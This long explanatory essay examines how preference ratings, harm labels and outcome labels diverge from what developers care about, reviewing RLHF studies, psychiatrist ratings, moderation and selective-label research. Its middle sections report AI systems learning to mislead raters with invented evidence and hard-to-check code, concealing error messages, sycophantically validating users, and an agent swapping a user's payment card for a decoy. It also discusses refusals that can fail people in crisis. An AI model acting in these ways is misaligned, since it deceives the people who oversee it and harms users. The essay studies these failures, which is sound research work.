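The loss that Ouyang and colleagues used comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how often people will choose one answer over another:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. If 75 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(75/25), or about 1.1 points. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A high score means that raters would prefer an answer to the alternatives, but all the answers could be wrong.

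The formula assumes a fixed probability that raters will prefer A to B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual interpretation, in which each rating is a noisy sample of one stable preference and disagreement is noise that more ratings will average out.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold such preferences. Fifty people recruited online chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

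Missing a swap shows that a written justification is poor evidence of a firm preference, but the original label may still be right, because participants had made their choices before each swap. Participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which is a more direct sign that these preferences are weak or vary between people.

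Wu also randomly swapped labels in the training data of two small reward models. Like other label noise, random swaps should shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs of answers by only 0.9 percentage points, so the usual test would barely show the damage.

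Label errors did more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped. Swapping the same number of labels among the clearest pairs flipped 23%. In the earlier example, maintainers' mistakes on borderline issues were harmless because most of those labels were still right. Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, which taught the model the wrong order.

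Language models used in place of human raters do not necessarily have steadier preferences. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the other response, nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu pressed the models to change their choice, the median model did so 91% of the time.

### Answers that raters cannot check

Even raters who prefer correct answers have to recognise them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

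*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of whether training on approval makes such mistakes more common. The test used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had found that human raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so this reward imitated their approval.

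Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

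| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

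Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the Chatbot Arena result, gives the change in correctness as −1.8. Random guessing would be wrong on half of the two-answer questions, so the readers in the first row did worse than chance after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so neither group was putting in less effort.

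The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and faulty programs could pass all of them. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

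Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the original study's code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the program cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic but had not mentioned it in their paper.

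Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full passage, while the other changes seem to have prevented the decline.

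They did not repeat the human study, the version with task-specific ratings, or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The raters in the original study had the full passages, so their error rates are still good evidence that people given three minutes are easy to mislead. The study is weaker evidence that a normal training run would produce a model that misleads them.

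### Work that raters do not see

A rater with plenty of time can still misjudge a model's work if part of it is hidden. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on feedback from people who watched flat images of it. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not tell this from a real grasp.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI assistant that installs software and can stop error messages from appearing in the log. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 points to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. A rater who sees an error message gives the attempt −5. If the log shows no error, the rater may suspect a hidden failure one time in five and give it 0.2 × −5 = −1. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the rater will prefer the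 silent log 98% of the time, even when the installation failed in both cases. (These numbers are invented.)

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for logs that depend only on what happened. If RLHF settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available, the assistant makes results look better than they are, puts effort into making a good impression (for example, by filling the log with needless detail), or does both. Raters' errors would cancel out on average if the raters knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, which the researchers call unrealistic. They did not measure real raters, so the proof shows the incentive but not how often models act on it.

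A language model judging an AI agent's work can miss much of the harm if it sees only part of the evidence. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, collected 66 cases of confirmed harm by AI agents in two test environments. A judge that read the record of the agent's actions and its final message found 35 of them (53%). A second judge, using the same language model and the same definitions of harm, could not see the record but could inspect the files and browser data that the agent left behind. Together the two judges found 62 (94%). In one case, an agent had replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, which looked like an ordinary edit in the record.

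The benefit was smaller in a third environment, where the pair found 77% of the harms and the first judge alone found 67%. The second judge also raised false alarms in 14 of 86 harmless cases there, compared with 6 for the first judge. But human annotators had labelled those cases from the record, which may have favoured the first judge. A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the one that inspected only the results, and made about half as many checks in the third environment. Human raters may behave differently, but a developer who shows them more evidence should check that they use it.

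### Style, length and agreement

Some features sway people even when they have all the information. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

Sharma and others analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer chatbot responses that matched the user's views, according to a summary by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives formal conditions under which a bias in preference data changes a model's behaviour. Roughly, if answers that endorse the user's beliefs earn a higher reward on average than the model's other answers, training will make the model endorse those beliefs more often. Casper and colleagues point out that models also show sycophancy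 before RLHF, so RLHF is not the only possible source.

Wen and colleagues cite an earlier model that learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and came to write longer but worse answers. Raters may account for only part of this effect. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when Wu swapped half of them, which left the labels with no information about what raters like. A reward model that learns little from its labels may therefore reward length on its own.

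*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of the answers got the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. All four kinds also became more common in a test about products for sale. The same training raised approval and made answers less honest, but this does not show that evaluators liked the misleading phrases themselves, since the answers may also have improved in other ways.

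### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these experiments, the rater was usually someone other than the person who needed the answer. The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that approval can also mislead when it comes from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

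The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update. But the trial measured approval, as the new reward signal did, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than its expert testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

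The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new models early and give feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. The company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would bring the label closer to a judgement made after the user has seen the results of the advice.

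### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that labels may also depend on a rater's state. They propose that people who annotate distressing material for long periods may start to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a share *f* of the ratings comes from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the average probability rises by *f* × δ. For example, if 20% of ratings are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% probability of choosing the comforting reply becomes 53%.

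In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a gap of only 0.12 points. Training can amplify its effect, because it multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift, as with the raters who favoured confident answers.

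These figures are illustrative, and the paper, which proposes an audit framework, offers no new measurements of raters or models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who rank chatbot answers. They plan a pilot study on three versions of the open model Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training. The pilot would test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, but it could not show that raters' distress had caused any difference. To show that, researchers would need companies' records of what each rater saw and chose, or an experiment that varied the raters' working conditions.

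### When preference is the target

Sometimes approval is the outcome the developer should measure. If a user wants a funnier wedding toast, the better version is largely the one the user finds funnier, so the user's choice is close to an outcome label. A contractor's choice is still a proxy, because the contractor may have a different sense of humour.

Preferences also have practical advantages. Casper and colleagues note that people can often judge good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it, and that a developer who learns from their judgements doesn't have to write a formula for the goal. Handwritten formulas can be easier to exploit. An earlier summarisation model, which Wen and colleagues mention, learned to score well on a standard measure of word overlap by writing barely readable text that a human rater would have rejected immediately.

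On questions of fact, ratings are more useful when raters have the means to check. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task were themselves human judgements, made by groups of three to five people with no time limit. In the programming task, where raters had ten minutes and could run the code, their verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with true correctness (0.49). Expertise does not remove this problem. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once merged.

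The 72% accuracy that Chandna and colleagues achieved is more encouraging, because their reward model had learned from the preferences of ordinary Chatbot Arena users, not from answers marked right or wrong. Such preferences can evidently steer a model towards correct answers when the reward model can check those answers against the source text. However, the result covers one reading task in which the passage contained every answer. Medical and legal questions seldom come with such a passage, and without one the reward model may have little to judge by except how convincing the answer sounds.

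## Ratings of harmfulness and actual harm

Developers also ask raters whether an answer is harmful, and use the labels to train safety classifiers and to steer chatbots away from unsafe replies. Any harm usually happens after the rating, to someone the rater will never meet. OpenAI stopped asking its InstructGPT contractors this question because answering it took too much guesswork. Raters who still have to answer it may instead judge something easier to see, such as the text's tone.

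### Four meanings of "harmful"

A "harmful" label can record any of four things:

- *Offence*: the wording is abusive, obscene or upsetting.
- *Rule-breaking*: the text violates a written policy.
- *Risk*: the text makes an injury more likely.
- *Injury*: someone suffered an injury, physical or psychological, after receiving the text.

Suppose two people each tell a chatbot late at night that they are worn out and no longer see the point of anything. The company's policy requires every reply to such a message to include a crisis line number. The chatbot tells the first person only that they are doing fine and will feel better after some sleep. That person phones a sister the next day and recovers. The chatbot's reply to the second person repeats their swearwords, gives the crisis number and offers to help write a message to a friend, but that person still gets hurt a week later.

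| Meaning of "harmful" | Reassuring reply | Blunt reply with crisis number |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | No | Yes, to some readers |
| Breaks the policy | Yes | No |
| Raises the risk of injury | Probably | Probably not |
| Injury followed | No | Yes |

The two invented replies get opposite labels in every row. A data set that combined all four kinds of label under the word "harmful" would train a model on contradictory labels for the same replies.

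Many moderation data sets merge several meanings into one label. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tests whether language models can separate them. Four models judged the same texts by three criteria: offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable help with something harmful, such as concrete steps. On one collection of real chatbot conversations, the models found 85% to 99% of the texts that the merged label marked as unsafe, but only 29% to 77% of the texts that offered usable help. They also tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language as offensive even when the criterion excluded it.

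In a set of online comments where few contained usable help, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a comment contained any 99% of the time, but it found only half of the comments that did. Zhang and colleagues derived the labels for the separate criteria from another language model's scores and had people check a sample, so some of the apparent misses may be errors in those labels.

### Harm as a comparison

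An injury that follows a reply may have nothing to do with it. A reply harms someone if they end up worse off than they would have been without it. Imagine 1,000 people in similar distress who all get the same reply:

- 960 would avoid injury with or without the reply.
- 20 would suffer an injury either way.
- 5 would suffer one only if they got the reply.
- 15 would suffer one only if they did not.

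With the reply, 25 people are injured, and a label for "injury followed" marks all 25 cases as harmful. The reply causes only five of these injuries. Without it, 35 people would be injured, so it reduces the total by ten even though it harms five people.

A developer who randomly gave the reply to some users and withheld it from others could estimate the two totals, 25 and 35 per 1,000. The experiment would not identify the five people the reply harmed, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. It would not even show that there were five, since the totals would be the same if the reply harmed nobody and protected ten.

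The result also depends on what "without the reply" means. The person might have closed the app, searched the web, called a friend or received a different reply. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot should compare their replies with each other. To decide whether to offer a chatbot to people in distress at all, it needs to know what they would do without one.

A rater cannot learn any of this from the text, because all 1,000 people received the same words. The rater has to give those words one label, and can at best estimate how the reply changes the average risk for the kind of person likely to receive it.

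### Psychiatrists rating mental-health replies

Experts might be expected to make that estimate more consistently than other raters. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. Four language models each wrote 90 of the replies, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote which. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, they independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The two factors about harm were how severe it could be and how likely the user was to act on harmful content.

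The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + leftover variation)

Variation between raters comes from some being stricter than others, and leftover variation comes from raters reacting differently to a particular reply. An ICC of 1 means that the ratings differ only because the replies do, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. None of the eight factors reached 0.30. Likelihood of harm scored 0.161, severity of harm 0.186, and "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" 0.087. The last covers whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot cannot do and when the user needs professional help.

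The interviews explain much of the disagreement about boundaries. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the more lenient one rated 4.

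The low ICCs for harm are harder to interpret. Each psychiatrist's average on the two harm factors was between 3.9 and 4.8, and the rubric defines a 5 for severity as "no foreseeable harm". (The paper's discussion at one point treats higher scores as more harm, which contradicts the rubric.) If most of the replies were about equally safe, the ICCs would be low even if the raters gave similar scores, because there would be little real difference between the replies.

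Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. Their scores differed from their shared average by 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The difference was slightly larger, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, but the six replies with the most disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm. These figures combine all eight factors, so the psychiatrists may have disagreed about empathy or disclaimers as much as about danger.

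The psychiatrists also described information they lacked. One warned that telling someone they are "doing fine" may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Another said the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater might imagine a different patient.

A developer would usually average such ratings. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a reply that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way, so a model trained on the average learns a standard that neither of them applied.

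More raters would make the average more stable. With an ICC of 0.087 for a single rater, about 32 psychiatrists would have to rate each reply for the average rating to reach an ICC of 0.75, which counts as excellent. But the average would still depend on how many strict and lenient psychiatrists the developer had hired. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the ratings separate, recording each expert's approach, and having a person review replies that experts disagree on.

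Averaging makes more sense for the likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists' scale for this factor refers to probabilities, so there is a true value to estimate, and individual errors may partly cancel out. Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects differences of principle rather than measurement error. Their evidence is strong for boundaries but weaker for harm, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once. The study therefore cannot show how often they would have disagreed with their own earlier scores. The study also included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

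### Asking about features and asking about rules

A company can reduce disagreement among raters by asking them to apply a detailed rule. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, another applied detailed guidelines on hate speech, and the third received only a short definition. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Detailed guidelines can therefore make raters much more consistent about which posts break a rule, but this consistency does not show that those posts cause more injuries than others.

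The wording of the question matters too. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of finding out whether something breaks a rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a large dog or an obscene comment. For each rule, 20 people labelled each of 2,000 items in each of two ways:

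- For *descriptive labels*, people said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the person reported any of the three.
- For *rule-based labels*, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons.

The descriptive labels produced more violations in all four settings, by up to 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. Three questions give a person three chances to report a feature by mistake, which could explain some of the difference. It cannot easily explain all of it, because people who had not seen the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Telling them what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes suited an office, did not remove the difference.

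Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they have to accuse someone of breaking a rule. Wrongly calling a skirt a violation could hurt the person wearing it, which is more serious than inaccurately describing the skirt as short.

When tested against rule-based labels, models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate than models trained on rule-based labels and wrongly flagged more items. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% random label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data. The rules were fictional and the participants came from one online platform, so the gap may be larger or smaller in real moderation.

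Some later studies have examined related questions without repeating this comparison. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open-source language models rate breaches of social norms as more wrong than people do. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and cited different parts of it when their decisions differed. When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, human annotators agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. In a pilot study for *PAM* (2025), a project that trains moderation filters on specific policies, human raters tended to confuse the general quality of a response with whether it complied with the policy.

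### Rated danger and measured effect in a biology laboratory

A trial can test whether help that looks dangerous changes what people can do. AI companies and governments worry that language models could help novices acquire laboratory skills with harmful uses, partly because the models outperform experts on some written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people with little laboratory experience over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

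Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three laboratory tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Someone who studied only the first group might have credited the models with its four successes, but a similar number of people succeeded without them.

The result is very uncertain. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The forecasters expected a ratio of 2.25, which is within this range. But they also expected a gap of 15 percentage points, which is not plausible given these counts. The counts are compatible with a success rate between about ten points lower and seven points higher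 with the models.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In a post hoc analysis that combined the tasks, people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without them, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. During the study, participants who used the models came to find them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

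The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. So few people finished the sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Completing the tasks is also a proxy for harm, since a person who gains a skill may never misuse it.

### The case for labelling risk

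A developer cannot ethically give people dangerous answers and wait to see who gets hurt. This is the best reason for a safety label to record risk, even where the goal is to prevent injury. The reassuring reply in the earlier example was risky even though the person happened to recover.

Some injuries, as with reverted patches, are also too rare to provide many training examples. At a rate of one injury per 100,000 conversations, a million conversations would provide only about ten examples. Following up on 3,000 conversations and finding no injuries would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000.

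These arguments justify choosing risk as the target, but a rater's estimate of risk can still be wrong. If raters mark every frank discussion of suicide as dangerous, a chatbot trained on their ratings will learn to refuse such conversations. Jafari and colleagues note that a refusal can feel dismissive to someone in crisis and fail to direct them to help. A refusal can therefore do harm when judged by the same comparison as any other reply, and a label that treats refusals as automatically safe doesn't count that harm.

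### Evidence that could calibrate a risk label

Risk labels are calibrated if, for example, harm follows about 10% of the replies labeled as having a 10% chance of harm. The psychiatrists' likelihood scale is almost in a form that a developer could test for calibration. A score of 4 means a 1% to 20% chance that the user will act on harmful content, and a score of 3 means 21% to 50%. Researchers could ask consenting users what they did after reading the replies and compare the answers with the scores. They would still need a comparison group to learn whether the replies had changed what people did.

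Trials can provide that comparison without exposing anyone to a reply that experts consider dangerous. A company could randomly give users one of two acceptable replies and record how many contact a crisis line or see a doctor. These outcomes are more common than injuries, so a smaller trial could detect a difference. But they are still proxies, so researchers would need separate evidence that they lead to fewer injuries.

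Incident reports are closer to actual harm than ratings are, and they can reveal dangers that raters had not considered. But they cover only injuries that someone noticed, connected with a chatbot and chose to report. Harm from delayed treatment may never appear in them. The reports also don't include the total number of conversations, so 20 reports about one kind of reply could come from 1,000 conversations or from 10 million.

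Reports also don't show what would have happened without the reply. In the example of 1,000 people, reports could cover at most the 25 who were injured, and they wouldn't distinguish the five whom the reply harmed from the 20 who would have been injured anyway. The 15 people it protected would have nothing to report. A developer who trained a model on the reports alone would teach it to avoid a reply that prevents more injuries than it causes.

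Incident reports are more useful when researchers compare them with similar conversations that did not end in injury. Raters could score both sets for risk without knowing which conversations ended in injury. If the replies that preceded injuries scored no higher than the others, the ratings might be missing something that contributes to harm, or the replies might have had little to do with the injuries. Higher scores would be some evidence that the ratings track harm, but people already in greater danger may receive different replies. Researchers would therefore need to match the conversations on what each person had written before the reply, which would require access to private chat records.

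## Should evaluators be trained on outcomes?

Beginner tags, approval ratings and harm labels all differ from the results that developers care about. An obvious remedy is to train on the results themselves. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An evaluator should predict the target outcome.
2. A trained model reproduces its labels.
3. People's judgements differ systematically from outcomes.
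4. Developers can observe outcomes for a fair sample of items.

If all four premises hold, developers should train evaluators on outcomes. Each premise holds for only some evaluators, and the fourth is the hardest to satisfy.

### Good decisions that end badly

A physician can make the right choice and the patient can still die. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) studied how people grade such choices. In their first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the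 same information in both versions.

The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and stated the main result in their title, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

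In another experiment, people favoured lucky decision makers even when the unlucky ones had chosen better. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning $20. The classmate drew first from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, and then from an ordinary deck. Switching decks makes more sense after a loss, because a losing card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards. But 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again after two wins, compared with 3 of 29 after two losses.

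An evaluator model trained on outcomes is less prone to this mistake because it learns from many cases at once, so luck in a single case is label noise that averages out. If 1,000 similar men have the operation and 80 die, a well-fitted model predicts a 92% chance of survival for each, and physicians whose patients died get the same score as the others.

To grade the decision, the evaluator needs more than a 92% chance of survival. It needs an outcome that covers everything at stake and a prediction for each available option. Refusing surgery carries no risk of dying on the operating table, so a model that predicted only survival over the next month would rate refusal higher. But if men who survive the operation live another 15 years on average, to age 70, surgery gives an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it.

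An evaluator can grade a decision or its result, and the right choice depends on what the grade is for. A maintainer choosing between two patches wants a forecast of how each will turn out. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with more work should ask whether its choices were sensible given what it could have known. Outcome labels can support both uses, as long as the model's features include only information available when the decision was made and there are many similar cases. For an unusual decision, there may be only one result to learn from. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is still fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. For example, a patient's death may suggest that the physician missed a warning sign.

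### Models that learn something other than their labels

Real models only approximate the probability of the label, and the approximation can be closer to something the labels do not record. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model to judge solutions to school maths problems one step at a time. The label for every step was whether the final answer was correct. The model's predictions agreed with that label on 77% of steps, but with human verdicts on whether the steps so far were correct on 85%.

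The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to maths, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model trained on outcomes has learned to predict them, and should test whether it has.

### When a biased judgement teaches more than an outcome

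Bail decisions are another example of judgements that differ systematically from results. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained one model to predict what judges decide and another to predict what defendants do. They conclude that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were a signal.

It does not follow that outcomes make better labels, because a single outcome can be very noisy. Suppose a developer wants to know how often beginners resolve a certain kind of issue, and the true rate is 50%. An outcome label is 1 or 0, so its average is right but individual labels have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Maintainers instead estimate the chance of success for each issue. Their estimates are 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The typical error of an average of *n* labels is:

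√(bias² + standard deviation² / *n*)

| Number of labels | Error with outcomes | Error with maintainers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 5.1 points |

The biased estimates are more accurate than the outcomes with 25 labels, equally accurate with 84, and less accurate with 400. Adding more estimates can't bring their error below 5 points, which is the error with 100 outcomes. A developer with 10,000 outcomes may still be in the 25-label case if the outcomes cover 400 kinds of issue, with 25 examples of each, and the model can learn little about one kind from the others.

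When raters are more biased, even a small set of outcome labels can be better than unlimited ratings. In the earlier example, raters' approval of confident and hedged answers differed by 16 points, although both kinds were correct equally often. With only 25 outcome labels for each kind, the typical error in the measured gap would be about 14 points, slightly less than the 16-point error that would remain with unlimited ratings.

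The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are unbiased. A label of 0 may mean only that a veteran took the issue first, and a file may look clean only because nobody has found its fault yet.

### Outcomes for a selected sample

Outcomes are often selective labels, which exist only for items that someone chose to act on. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) discusses bail cases, where only released defendants have outcomes and judges do not release a random sample. The core difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

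Suppose maintainers receive 100 patches and merge 50, and 5 of the merged patches later fail. The failure rate among merged patches is 10%, but nobody knows how many of the other 50 would have failed. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the unmerged patches would have failed, to 55%, if all of them would have.

More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. With 10,000 patches, 5,000 merges and 500 failures, it would still run from 5% to 55%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) treats selective labels as an identification problem, which means that no amount of such data can determine a single answer. The problem arises when past decisions depended on something the data do not record.

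Assumptions can narrow the range. If the rejected patches would have failed at least as often as the merged ones, the overall failure rate is at least 10%. If they would have failed at most three times as often, it is at most (5 + 15) / 100 = 20%. We cannot confirm either assumption from the merge records. The first could be false if maintainers reject sound patches for their style.

Selection can also mislead a model in training. For example, maintainers might merge long patches only after an unusually careful reading that the data doesn't record. The long patches they merge would rarely fail, so a model trained on those results would rate long patches as safe, including those a careful reader would have rejected.

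Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that they often fail here, even if the data record everything that influenced the decisions. For example, giving more weight to under-represented items cannot help with a kind of patch that maintainers never merge, because there are no examples to weight. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps with experts' decisions. Guerdan and colleagues summarise the method as using the expert's decision as the label where experts decide consistently, and the observed outcome elsewhere. A developer who uses this method depends on human judgement for the items that have no outcomes.

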